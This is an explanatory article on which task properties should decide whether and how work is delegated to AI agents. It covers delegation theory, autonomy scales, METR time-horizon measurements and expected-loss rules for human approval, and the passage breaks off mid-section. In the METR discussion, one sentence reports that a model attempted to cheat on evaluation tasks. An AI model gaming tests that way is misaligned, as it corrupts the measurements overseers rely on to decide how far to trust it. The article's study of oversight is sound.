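# Which properties of a task should decide whether and how it is delegated

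## What is delegation, and which properties of a task are said to matter?

In delegation, one party (the delegator) hands a task to another (the delegatee), who carries it out on the delegator's behalf. Managers delegate to staff, and firms delegate to contractors. People now also delegate to AI agents, which are software systems that are built around one or more AI models and take actions in an environment such as a computer or a website. These agents also delegate to one another and sometimes to people. The delegator must decide whether to delegate the task, who should get it, and how much oversight it needs. Oversight means everything the delegator or a third party does to check, approve, correct or stop the work.

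Whether and how to delegate depends on the task as well as on how able the delegatee is and how far it can be trusted. An agent may need the same few clicks to book a restaurant table as to wire the deposit on a house, but hardly anyone would delegate both on the same terms.

### More than splitting a task

*Task delegation from AI to humans* (Guggenberger, Lämmermann and colleagues, 2023) adopts Baird and Maruping's earlier definition of delegation as "the transfer of rights and responsibilities for task execution and outcomes to another". A program that sorts a long list by cutting it in two and sorting each half has split a task, but has not delegated it in this sense. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, makes the same distinction. On its account, the delegatee receives authority, which is permission to act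 (for example, access to an account or a budget), and responsibility, which is the duty to get the task done. Because both have been transferred, someone must also be accountable, meaning that they must answer for the outcome.

Tomašev and colleagues want AI agents to remain accountable for work they pass on. If A delegates a task to B and B delegates part of it to C, A holds B to account for the whole task, and B must seek redress from C under their own agreement. A wedding planner is in B's position when she promises a couple dinner for eighty and hires a caterer. If the caterer fails to turn up, the couple will complain to her, and she cannot send them to argue with the caterer.

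The idea that delegation needs a theory of its own predates language models by decades. Castelfranchi and Falcone (1998), in *Towards a theory of delegation for agent-based systems*, started from the observation that one of the main notions of a software "agent" already involves doing a task on behalf of someone else. In their theory, which they restated a year later in *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*, agent A delegates when it needs or likes an action of agent B and includes that action in its own plan. A delegates a pair, τ = (α, g), where α is the action and g is the state of the world that α should bring about.

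Delegation can be closed or open, depending on how fully A specifies the pair. In closed delegation, A spells out α ("collect the parcel from counter four at noon"). In open delegation, A may name only g ("get me the parcel today") and leave B to find a way. Convenience is one reason to leave the task open, but Falcone and Castelfranchi put more weight on A's ignorance, since A often lacks the local, up-to-date knowledge needed to specify the action properly. However, the more B decides for itself, the more likely the result is to differ from what A had in mind.

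They also distinguish weak delegation, in which A exploits something B was going to do anyway, from strict delegation, in which B knows that A is relying on it and agrees. A driver who follows a taxi to find the airport has delegated weakly, and has no grounds for complaint if the taxi goes somewhere else. Finally, A can check the result itself, leave the checking to B, assign it to a third agent, or drop it. B gains autonomy with each decision and each check that A gives up.

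### Person to AI, AI to AI, AI to person

Tomašev and colleagues allow either party to be a person or an AI system, so three combinations involve AI. The most familiar is a person delegating to an AI agent. For example, a student might tell an agent to search a folder of receipts and financial-aid papers for the tuition due date, a task from *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students' trust in a general-purpose agent.

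An AI can delegate to another AI. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) gives the example of a person who asks an ordinary chatbot a medical question, which the chatbot answers by calling on a second agent with specialised medical knowledge. The chatbot is both the person's delegatee and the second agent's delegator.

AI also delegates to people, though this direction gets less attention. A ride-hailing app does this when it sends a driver to a passenger. Guggenberger and colleagues describe another example, the company Vara's breast-screening system, which settles the mammograms it is confident about and refers the uncertain ones to a radiologist. In a retrospective analysis of screening data that they cite, this arrangement beat both the AI and the radiologist working alone on sensitivity (the share of cancers caught) and specificity (the share of healthy women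 correctly cleared). Delegating to people also raises the question of their welfare, which on the usual view does not arise with software. Tomašev and colleagues point to a growing literature that links management by algorithm to stress and worse jobs.

### The eleven characteristics

The idea that oversight should fit the task comes from contingency theory in the study of organisations. As Tomašev and colleagues summarise it, no organisational structure is best everywhere, and the right one depends on constraints inside and outside the organisation. They apply this to AI, arguing that the amount of oversight, the ability required of the delegatee and the involvement of people should all match the task and change when it changes. In their view, a fixed hierarchy of checks is enough in stable conditions, but under high uncertainty people should step in when trouble arises rather than at checkpoints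 set beforehand. They argue by analogy from human organisations and do not test whether the claim holds for software.

To match oversight to the task, one needs a way to describe tasks, and their paper offers eleven characteristics:

- Complexity is how difficult the task is, which usually rises with the number of steps and the reasoning they need.
- Criticality is how severe the consequences are if the delegatee does the task badly.
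- Uncertainty is how unclear the request, the circumstances or the chance of success are.
- Duration is how long the work takes, from an instant to several weeks.
- Cost is what the work consumes in money or computation, including fees for the use of models and other services.
- Resource requirements are the tools, computing power, data permissions or human skills without which nobody could do the task.
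- Constraints are the operational, ethical and legal limits within which the delegatee must stay.
- Verifiability is how easily and cheaply someone can show the result to be right or wrong.
- Reversibility is how far, how fast and at what cost someone can undo the effects.
- Contextuality is how much background information the delegatee needs to do the task well, and how sensitive that information is.
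- Subjectivity is how far success depends on someone's preference and not on fact.

Resource requirements and constraints mostly determine whether an agent can take on a task at all. An agent without access to the patient records cannot summarise them, and if the law reserves a signature for a doctor, no amount of oversight makes the agent's signature valid. The other nine properties come in degrees, which should determine how closely the delegator watches and whether to choose someone else.

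The list is a proposal, and the paper reports no experiment. A test could rate tasks on these characteristics, delegate them accordingly, and compare the number of failures with that under a simpler rule. *AESP* (2026), which proposes a protocol for economic transactions by AI agents, describes the paper as a conceptual treatment that leaves implementation open, and that seems fair. The definitions have no units or weights. The eleven characteristics are also not independent of one another, since a task with more steps will tend to take longer and cost more.

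These properties can vary independently, even in ordinary tasks. *Assistant or Actor?* deliberately varied privacy exposure, severity of consequences and reversibility across its tasks. One task was to draft and send an email to a professor, which is simple work, but the email can't be recalled once it is sent. Another was to compare three internship offers by salary, commute, flexibility and projects. The student can freely ignore the resulting recommendation, but whether it is a good one depends on what the student cares about. A single score for "risk" would hide this difference, which affects the kind of oversight each task needs. The email calls for a review before it is sent, and the internship comparison calls for a conversation about preferences before it starts.

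*Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do* (Lubars and Tan, 2019) uses a different list of four factors: motivation, difficulty, risk and trust. Risk covers uncertainty and the impact of failure, so it overlaps with the DeepMind list, but the components of the four factors include neither verifiability nor reversibility. Lubars and Tan also consider whether the person wants to do the task, which the DeepMind list leaves out. An aspiring novelist, for example, may want to write regardless of how well a machine does it. Lubars and Tan set out to explain which tasks people would like to hand over, whereas Tomašev and colleagues want to say how a delegator should proceed.

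### What belongs to the task and what to the delegatee

Motivation belongs to the delegator and trust concerns the delegatee, so it is useful to distinguish both from properties of the task, such as criticality. Lubars and Tan, drawing on Castelfranchi and Falcone, call delegation a bet. A bet has odds and stakes, and choosing a more reliable agent improves the odds without changing the stakes. For example, an email sent to the wrong professor can't be retrieved, even if an excellent agent sent it.

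Whether a task is complex depends partly on who does it, so a description of a task as complex is incomplete unless it specifies the person. Lubars and Tan frame difficulty as an interplay between what a task requires and a person's ability to meet those requirements. For example, a lawyer from Lisbon could read a contract in Portuguese in an afternoon, but someone who knows only English could not read it.

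Verifiability also depends on who does the checking. Tomašev and colleagues note that a delegator can inspect an outcome directly only with the capability, tools and authority to do so. For example, a programmer with a set of automated tests can check a short piece of code that computes delivery charges in seconds, while a shopkeeper who cannot read code must either pay someone who can or wait for customers to complain. Under contract-first decomposition, the central safety rule of their framework, the delegator splits a task until each part has an outcome that can be checked, and only then delegates. How far the task must be split therefore depends on which checks are available.

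Uncertainty depends partly on the delegatee, because the chance of success varies with who does the task, even though a vague request is vague whoever receives it. A delegator who switches to a new model or gets a better test therefore has to reconsider complexity, verifiability and part of uncertainty, but can usually keep the same judgement of criticality.

### From "person only" to "AI only"

Delegation is usually a matter of degree. Lubars and Tan use a four-step scale: the person works alone, the person leads and the AI assists, the AI leads and the person assists, or the AI works alone. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces such scales back to ten levels that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for controlling undersea machines remotely.

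Later scales grade different things. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes scales based on the agent's performance, the agent's role towards the user, and the user's role towards the agent. The last kind is the most useful to a delegator, who can choose their own role. Feng and colleagues define five user roles and apply each to the same request, for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, using the same model and tools.

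| User's role | Who plans the work | How the user can intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The user | Directs the work throughout and calls on the agent for search terms or summaries |
| Collaborator | Both | Edits the plan, divides the work and can take over at any time |
| Consultant | The agent, with the user's advice | Comments, pauses the agent and requests changes, but may have no way to take over |
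| Approver | The agent | Supplies passwords, helps when the agent is stuck and signs off consequential actions |
| Observer | The agent | Reads the activity log and can press an emergency off-switch |

The model and tools are held constant because autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent may still have to consult its user before each action, and a less capable one can run unattended if the task is simple and narrow enough. Some scales number their levels in opposite directions. In Feng and colleagues' scheme, the user at level 5 is an observer who does almost nothing. In the Human Agency Scale of *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), H5 means that the agent cannot function without continuous human involvement.

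For oversight, the distinction on these scales between per-action approval and supervision within limits matters more than the exact number of steps. In per-action approval, a person must agree to each action before it happens. In supervision within limits, a person sets bounds in advance, watches, and can stop the agent. People often call the first "human in the loop" and the second "human on the loop", and AI Forum New Zealand's *Define Human Oversight Points* uses the terms in roughly this way. But Lubars and Tan use "human in the loop" for any AI that leads and asks for confirmation when appropriate, which may be far less often than before every action.

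*Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) gives a formal version of supervision within limits. Institutions, it observes, already delegate by ratifying rules and not every single act. The rules mark out a "delegation envelope", a set of actions that the agent may take unasked. At the boundary the agent must ask, and outside it the agent must escalate or abstain. An action a belongs to the envelope if it passes four tests: semantic, evidentiary, procedural and institutional (roughly, that it fits the request, rests on adequate evidence, follows the procedure and lies within the agent's authority). Since an agent can often only estimate whether an action passes, there is also a probabilistic version, in which the agent may act when

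Pr[a passes all four tests] ≥ α(R(a)).

Here R(a) is the severity of the action, and α is a threshold that never falls as severity rises. Suppose a shop sets α at 0.90 for a refund of €20 and at 0.99 for one of €2,000, and the agent puts the probability at 0.95 in both cases. It pays the small refund and passes the large one to a person. If the probability rests on the model's own judgement, an overconfident agent will handle more cases itself than it should. Tomašev and colleagues point out that current models are prone to overconfidence even when they are wrong.

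## How do complexity, duration and cost change what should be delegated?

Some tasks are too small to be worth delegating. Telling an agent which file to rename and what to call it takes at least as long as renaming it yourself. Other tasks are so long that the agent will probably make a mistake somewhere.

### The complexity floor

Tomašev and colleagues use "delegation overhead" to mean the work of negotiating, drawing up the terms and verifying the result, plus the delegator's own computation. This overhead sets a "complexity floor". They argue that below this floor the delegator can skip the delegation procedure and simply carry out the task, if the task is short, certain and low-stakes.

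As an inequality, delegation pays only if

S + F + V + (1 − p)R < D.

D is the delegator's cost of doing the task, S the cost of specifying it, F the delegatee's fee, V the cost of checking, p the chance of success, and R the cost of fixing a failure.

Suppose a bookkeeper needs 3 minutes to enter a receipt by hand. Writing instructions for an agent takes her 10 minutes, however many receipts there are, and checking each entry takes half a minute. The agent gets 95% of the entries right, she re-enters the rest, and the fee is small enough to ignore. For n receipts, delegation takes her 10 + 0.65n minutes, compared with 3n by hand. She loses about half a minute by delegating four receipts and saves almost two minutes by delegating five. With forty, she spends 36 minutes instead of 120.

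If she can reuse the instructions next month, S drops to almost zero and even a single receipt is worth delegating. But if checking an entry took as long as making it, delegating would never save her time, no matter how many receipts she had.

### Why errors compound

Suppose a task has n steps, the agent gets each one right with probability q, independently of the others, and a single wrong step spoils the result. The task succeeds with probability qⁿ. At 99% per step, a 20-step task succeeds 82% of the time and a 100-step task only 37%. If a check catches and repairs 80% of the errors at each step, the error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.2%, and the 100-step task succeeds about 82% of the time, as often as the 20-step task did without checks.

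Checking every step is expensive, so the delegator may prefer to space the checks out. Suppose that a check costs as much as four steps of work, never misses an error, and sends the agent back to the last point that passed. With m steps between checks, a 100-step task costs on average

(100/m) × (m + 4) / 0.99ᵐ.

With a single check at the end, the task takes 284 steps' worth of work, because the agent needs 2.7 attempts on average and starts each one from scratch. Checking every 5 steps reduces this to 189, and checking every 20 steps reduces it to 147, which is close to the minimum. An agent with a quarter of the error rate would still need checks, but about half as often (every 38 steps instead of every 18).

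Real errors are not independent, and an agent that notices its own mistakes will do better than the formula predicts. But if an agent misreads the request at the first step, it may carry out the other 99 correctly and still deliver the wrong thing, which is a reason to place one check very early.

The plan itself can also go out of date during a long task. An agent that spends three weeks organising a conference might learn in the second week that the venue has closed, and checking the invitations for errors won't help. Tomašev and colleagues therefore argue that a fixed plan is not enough for long or uncertain tasks. In their scheme, the delegator reconsiders the plan when the request changes, an outside service fails or the price of computation jumps. It also does so when the delegatee exceeds its budget, fails an intermediate check or stops responding. It may then give the rest of the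 work to someone else. Switching midway wastes effort, so it is worthwhile only if the replacement's advantage outweighs that loss. Checkpoints reduce the loss because the replacement can start from the last piece of work that passed.

### How long a task can an agent finish?

Steps are hard to count, so researchers have mostly used time as a stand-in. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* is a running tracker from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It measures each task's length as the geometric mean of their times on successful attempts, or uses an estimate if there is no reliable time. It then runs an AI agent on every task several times and fits a curve of success rate against task length. The agent's 50% and 80% time horizons are the task lengths at which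 the curve crosses those success rates.

| Model and suite | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, original suite | 59 min | 15 min | 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, original suite | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, current suite | 4.9 h | 49 min | 0.17 |
| GPT-5.2, current suite | 5.9 h | 66 min | 0.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, current suite | 12.0 h | 70 min | 0.10 |

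The figures for the current suite come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which read them from METR's data file in October 2026. The 80% column is more useful for deciding what to delegate, and it shows much smaller increases. Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon more than doubled, while the 80% horizon rose from 49 to 70 minutes.

An agent's time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks it can complete, expressed as the time people take to do them. METR (2026) clarified in a January note on the measure's limitations that a twelve-hour horizon does not mean the agent can work alone for twelve hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The people whose times METR uses have little background in each task, like new hires, so a job that takes an experienced employee twenty minutes may count as a much longer task on METR's scale.

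The longest horizons are also the least certain. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to about 60 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the suite is nearly saturated, and that the longest tasks are few and their times are more often guessed than measured. A handful of tasks can change the result substantially. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) reported that leaving out the publicly available tasks lowered Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 h 59 min to 7 h 11 min. GPT-5.6 Sol's measured horizon depended heavily on how METR (2026) treated the model's attempts to cheat.

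METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), responds to this problem. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review report, the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and models are still weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding.

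Task length is an uneven guide to difficulty, even well inside the measured range. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a human needs. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty for the AI hardly rose at all. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks therefore adds much less difficulty for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A delegator who trusts an agent with five-minute software jobs has little reason to refuse it twenty-minute ones just because they are longer.

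### Does an agent fail at a constant rate?

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple account of these curves. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work, however far it has already come. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive isotope, and the 50% horizon h is its half-life:

P(success on a task of length t) = 2^(−t/h).

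If an agent's failure rate stays constant throughout a task, doubling the task's length squares the chance of success. An agent that completes a one-day task half the time would complete a two-day task a quarter of the time. The task length at which the agent succeeds 80% of the time (its 80% horizon) should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.32, of its 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon should be about a seventieth.

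Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratio of 0.25 was close enough to the prediction of Ord's model, given the noise, but Opus 4.5's ratio of 0.09 on the original suite is not. A low ratio means success falls off more gradually with length than the model predicts, so the agent does worse than expected on short tasks and better than expected on long ones. Hamilton (2026) fitted a more flexible Weibull curve, which has a parameter k that allows the failure rate to change. The rate is constant when k = 1 and falls as the task goes on when k is below 1. The estimates of k for AI agents clustered around 0.6, which implies a ratio of about 0.15. In February 2026, Ord accepted in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that this analysis had overturned his hypothesis.

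However, the ratio is weaker evidence than it looks, because METR does not observe the two horizons separately. It reads both off one fitted curve, for which its March note gives the formula

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β).

The ratio therefore depends only on β, the slope of the curve, which is sensitive to occasional failures on very easy tasks. When METR counted Opus 4.6 as succeeding on every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 and its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over 2 hours, which raised the ratio from 0.10 to above 0.2. Other reasonable curves raise recent models' 80% horizons by up to 100% and cut their 50% horizons by up to 35%. A curve that changed both of Opus 4.6's horizons by those maximum amounts would raise its ratio to 0.30, close to what Ord's model predicts. Opus 4.5's ratio rose from 0.09 to 0.17 without any change in the model, after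 METR enlarged its task suite and corrected its fitting method.

A second difficulty, which Ord mentioned in a 2025 footnote, is that tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty, and a mixture of constant failure rates looks like a falling one. If an agent has a half-life of 15 minutes on half of its tasks and 16 hours on the other half, its 80% horizon over the whole set is about 11 minutes and its 50% horizon about 66, a ratio of 0.16. Its failure rate seems to fall, though it never changes within any task, because the longer tasks that the agent still completes are the ones it was good at. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) makes the general point that whenever METR's curve gives a ratio of a quarter or less, some mixture of constant rates could have produced the whole curve.

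METR's data look like a mixture. GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was about 2 h 17 min, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Zhao compares repeated runs of the same task to distinguish between the two explanations. If every task has its own constant failure rate, two runs of a task will both succeed about as often as a single run succeeds on tasks twice as long. If the rate falls during a run, the equivalent tasks will be more than twice as long, and if it rises, less than twice. Zhao finds no model in METR's data for which the evidence clearly favours a falling rate, and for the five strongest models in the original release, it favours a rising one. With the newer suite, that result disappears when the analysis includes only tasks that people were timed on. The preprint also relies on assumptions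 that cannot be verified with METR's data, including that difficulty is distributed the same way among long and short tasks.

A falling failure rate would favour early checks and a rising one late checks. Until it is known which holds, even spacing is a sensible default. The time horizons are of little use to anyone who needs an agent to be right 99% of the time. Ord notes that the 99% horizon is a twentieth as long under the Weibull model as under METR's own curve, and that the data do not favour either. Anyone who needs that reliability has to test the agent on their own kind of task, and needs about 300 runs without a failure to be 95% confident that it succeeds at least 99% of the time.

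### Messy tasks and work inside companies

Unlike most work, METR's tasks are self-contained and precisely specified, and a program can score them. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced time horizons in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, where they also rated tasks for "messiness", meaning features that they expected to make a task harder and to affect AI models' performance. They listed ways in which their unusually tidy suite differs from real work, and Ord cites three of them: automatic scoring, no interaction with other agents, and generous limits on resources.

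Two contractors and one researcher labelled the tasks. Success rates tended to be low on long, messy tasks and high on short, clean ones. The size of messiness's effect is hard to estimate because messier tasks also tended to be longer, and the suite had very few short tasks with a high messiness score. Kwa and colleagues also warn that they selected the factors partly because they seemed difficult for the models of the time, which probably exaggerates the link with failure. However, METR's later finding that agents' performance drops substantially when their work is scored holistically rather than by an algorithm is consistent with that link.

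AI companies' internal figures cover work that is less tidy than benchmark tasks, but the companies are measuring their own products. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents complete its researchers' tasks on their own. From March to October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

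These numbers allow a rough test of Ord's original rule, under which doubling a task's length squares the success rate. The square of 46% is 21%, but OpenAI reports 35% for tasks about twice as long. The March figure is also higher than the rule predicts, at 13% rather than 5%. A mixture of easy and hard tasks could again explain the gap, and OpenAI's breakdown shows such a mixture. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. The kind of work therefore made a bigger difference than doubling the length.

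Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses the same data to argue against METR's curve. He calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of around 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, whereas extrapolations from benchmarks give lengths 33 and 41 times greater. Part of the gap comes from how METR measured human time, since an expert who knows the code may be up to ten times faster than the people it timed, but a tenfold correction would still leave a gap of three or four times. His OpenAI figure also includes his own adjustment for ambiguous requests and broken tools. A delegator who sees "four hours at 80%" on a benchmark should expect a lower success rate on four-hour jobs from a real backlog.

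### Choosing the delegatee

Agents can be expensive. In October 2026, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, and the 90th percentile was $23,000. Tomašev and colleagues note that better agents typically charge more, so the delegator has to weigh quality against cost. They suggest first discarding any option that is worse than another in some respect and better in none, though this usually leaves more than one option.

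The remaining comparison is the cost of a finished task. If each attempt costs a fee F plus V for checking, and succeeds with probability p, then each success costs (F + V)/p on average. Suppose a cheap model costs €0.50 per attempt and succeeds 60% of the time, while a strong one costs €4 and succeeds 90% of the time. If a person must spend €10 worth of time checking each attempt, the cheap model costs €17.50 per success and the strong one €15.56. If an automatic test checks each attempt for €0.05, the cheap model costs €0.92 per success and the strong one €4.50. A higher fee is often worth paying when a person does the checking, because there are fewer failures to inspect.

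Length changes the comparison too. *Agent economics*, a back-of-the-envelope estimate from the Effective Altruism Forum, combines Ord's half-life with the price of running models. A person's cost grows in proportion to the length of a task. An agent's cost per success grows exponentially, because more and more attempts fail. If people cost r times as much as the agent per hour of human work, and checking is free, the agent is cheaper up to a length of

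t = h × log₂ r.

At r = 20, the limit is 4.3 half-lives. Halving the agent's price adds only one half-life to the limit, while doubling the half-life doubles the limit, so a more reliable model is usually worth more than a cheaper one for long tasks. The estimate has the same weaknesses as the constant-rate model. It also assumes that the delegator restarts from the beginning after each failure, which checkpoints would avoid.

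Both calculations also assume that another attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, but GPT-5's record contradicts this. Suppose GPT-5 always solves a third of the tasks, never solves another third, and has a 50% chance on each attempt at the rest. Its first attempt succeeds half the time. After two failures, a third attempt has only a 10% chance of success, because the task is probably one that GPT-5 can't solve. At that point the delegator should try a different model or a person.

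A delegatee's record on the particular kind of task is a better basis for choosing between a specialist and a generalist than a single overall score. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports OpenAI's figures by kind of work: agents succeeded on 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis and 43% of building research infrastructure. An overall score would mislead a delegator about most of these. Tomašev and colleagues argue that narrow sub-tasks are easier to match with a suitable delegatee than broad requests, which favours splitting the work among specialists. But each extra delegatee brings another round of specifying and checking, and a part below the complexity floor is not worth handing over separately.

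Splitting a task among several agents does not by itself make it more likely to succeed. Under a constant failure rate, six ten-minute pieces have the same combined chance of success as one hour-long task, because every piece must succeed. Any benefit has to come from a better match between agents and pieces, from checks between the pieces, or from speed. METR's definition of a task helps identify where splitting can save time. Under that definition, a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since many agents could work on them at once. METR's example of a truly long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. A second agent would need that whole history to be useful, so it will often be cheaper to let the first one continue.

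## How much oversight do the stakes and the chance of error justify?

After choosing an agent, a delegator must decide whether someone should approve its work before it takes effect. Expected loss, which is the probability of an error multiplied by its cost, is a better guide to this decision than criticality alone. A €20 mistake that happens every other time may need a check even when a €10,000 mistake that almost never happens does not.

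### The expected-loss rule

Suppose an agent makes an error with probability e. The delegator gains G if the action is right and loses L if it is wrong, so without approval the average result is

(1 − e)G − eL.

Now suppose a reviewer looks at each action beforehand, at a cost of C, and catches and corrects a share f of the errors. Each correction turns a loss of L into a gain of G, an improvement of G + L. The reviewer makes such a correction in a share e × f of all cases, so approval pays when

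e × f × (G + L) > C.

If C is €5 and the reviewer catches every error, approval pays for itself when G + L is €100 and the agent errs more than 5% of the time. When G + L is €10,000, the threshold falls to 0.05%, or one action in 2,000. If the reviewer misses half of the errors, both thresholds double, to 10% and 0.1%.

The formula assumes that the reviewer can correct errors and never refuses a correct action. A reviewer who can only block a bad action saves L but does not gain G, so the condition becomes e × f × L > C. Wrong refusals can matter even more. If the reviewer permanently refuses 2% of correct actions, each worth €5,000, the lost business costs about €100 per action, twenty times as much as the reviewer's time. This raises the threshold in the €10,000 case from 0.05% to about 1%.

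Because the chance of error varies between actions, it can be worth reviewing only some of them. If the chance were the same for every action, the delegator should review either all of them or none. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 refunds with G + L = €100 and gets 20 of them wrong. Reviewing them all would cost €5,000 and save €2,000. But if 15 of the errors are among the 100 refunds for damaged goods, reviewing only those costs €500 and saves €1,500. A delegator who knows where an agent goes wrong can therefore get most of the benefit of approval at a much lower cost.

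### Chow, Horvitz and learning to defer

Chow (1970) worked out the core of this rule for systems that classify things, such as images, and may decline to answer. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives the modern statement, in which a wrong answer has a loss of 1, a right answer has a loss of 0, and declining has a loss of c. The system should answer only if the probability that its best guess is right is above 1 − c. Otherwise it should reject the case, which usually means passing it to a person. If the reviewer catches every error, this is the expected-loss rule with c = C/(G + L). The loss from declining can also vary from case to case, since interrupting a surgeon is more disruptive during an operation than at her desk.

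A delegator can use Chow's rule without knowing the exact error rate. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of c = 0.2, where it is enough to know that the probability is above 0.8, and whether it is above 0.88 or 0.96 doesn't affect the decision.

Chow's rule assigns a fixed penalty to handing a case to a person. Later research on "learning to defer" also considers how good that person is at each kind of case. Suppose a model is 85% sure of its reading of a chest scan and of a wrist scan, and the radiologist on duty is right about 97% of such chest scans but only 80% of such wrist scans. Chow's rule with a single penalty treats the two scans alike. A system that has learned from the radiologist's past decisions would hand over the chest scan and keep the wrist scan.

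Sometimes the agent can ask a question instead of handing over the case. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that read a user's incoming email and estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule an appointment. LookOut could open the calendar and fill in the appointment, ask whether the user wanted this, or do nothing. Horvitz assigned a utility between 0 and 1 to each outcome, and LookOut chose the option with the highest expected utility.

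For example, suppose the utilities are as follows:

| LookOut's choice | User wants the appointment | User does not |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0 |
| Ask | 0.85 | 0.6 |
| Do nothing | 0.3 | 0.8 |

If p is the probability that the user wants the appointment, asking has an expected utility of 0.85p + 0.6(1 − p), and the expected utilities of acting and doing nothing are calculated the same way. Doing nothing is best when p is below 27%, asking is best between 27% and 80%, and acting is best above 80%. If the user is busy and an unwanted question is more annoying, so that its utility falls from 0.6 to 0.4, LookOut should ask only when p is between 42% and 73%.

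LookOut's users could also set the two thresholds directly. Horvitz pointed out that anyone who does so implicitly assumes some set of utilities. A company that requires approval whenever the chance of error exceeds 1% does the same. If each approval costs €5 and catches every error, the company is behaving as if G + L were €500, and it can check whether that figure is about right.

Horvitz also recommended that a program do less when it is unsure. If LookOut could not work out the day and time of a meeting, it showed the user the relevant week of the calendar instead of guessing. Many delegated tasks similarly have a smaller version with low enough stakes for the agent to go ahead, such as drafting a reply without sending it.

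### Where the calculation breaks down

The rule depends on probabilities and costs that delegators often do not know. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls exact knowledge of the probabilities "impossible in practice" and notes that the costs are usually unknown too. According to *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010), Fumera and colleagues showed that Chow's rule performs poorly when the estimated probabilities contain significant errors.

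One remedy is to choose the cut-offs from a record of how often the system was right at each score, without treating the score as a probability. *Abstaining Classification* reports that a method of this kind is equivalent to Chow's rule in theory but has done better on real data. The method still requires someone to specify the costs, and *Performance measures for classification systems with rejection* (2015) cautions that designing a cost function for every problem may not be feasible. A delegator who cannot assign costs to errors can instead estimate how many cases people have time to review and send them the most doubtful ones.

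Overconfident models make the problem worse because the cases that need review tend to look safe. Suppose an agent reports a 1% chance of error when the true figure is 8%. With C = €5 and G + L = €100, the delegator skips approval and loses on average €3 more per action than if someone had reviewed every action. The delegator can correct for this by comparing the agent's stated confidence with its results. If the agent was right only 92% of the time when it reported 99% confidence, the delegator should treat a reported 99% as 92%.

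It is harder to decide how much oversight rare catastrophes justify. Suppose each action has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a €50 million loss. The expected loss is €50 per action, so a €5 check that always catches the error is well worth buying. If the chance is really one in 100 million, the expected loss is 50 cents and the check is not worth €5. It would take about three million runs without a failure to be 95% confident that the chance is below one in a million, so hardly anyone will know which case they are in. Even if the probability were known, the expected loss would not be enough to decide, because a company with €5 million in reserves would not survive the loss and has good reason to pay more than €50 per action to avoid it. A reviewer who has approved hundreds of thousands of harmless actions is also unlikely to catch every harmful one.

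Errors can also come all at once. An average error rate of 2% might mean 20 wrong refunds in every thousand, or a 2% chance that the agent has misread the refund policy and gets all thousand wrong. The expected loss is the same, but a shop could absorb 20 wrong refunds much more easily than a thousand. Tomašev and colleagues raise this concern about economies of agents, where many agents could fail together because they rely on the same few underlying models.

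Finally, the delegator may leave out losses that fall on other people. Suppose an employer's agent wrongly rejects 1% of job applicants, and each mistake costs the employer €100 and the applicant €4,000. A €5 check that catches every mistake would save the employer an average of €1 per applicant, so the employer skips it. The check would save €41 per applicant if both losses were counted. A more accurate error rate would not change the employer's decision. This is a reason for the law to require some checks that delegators would not choose to make.

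### Ask, replan or run a trial

A 10% chance of failure can come from an unclear request, a changing environment or an unproven delegatee. The expected-loss rule treats these causes alike, but they need different responses.

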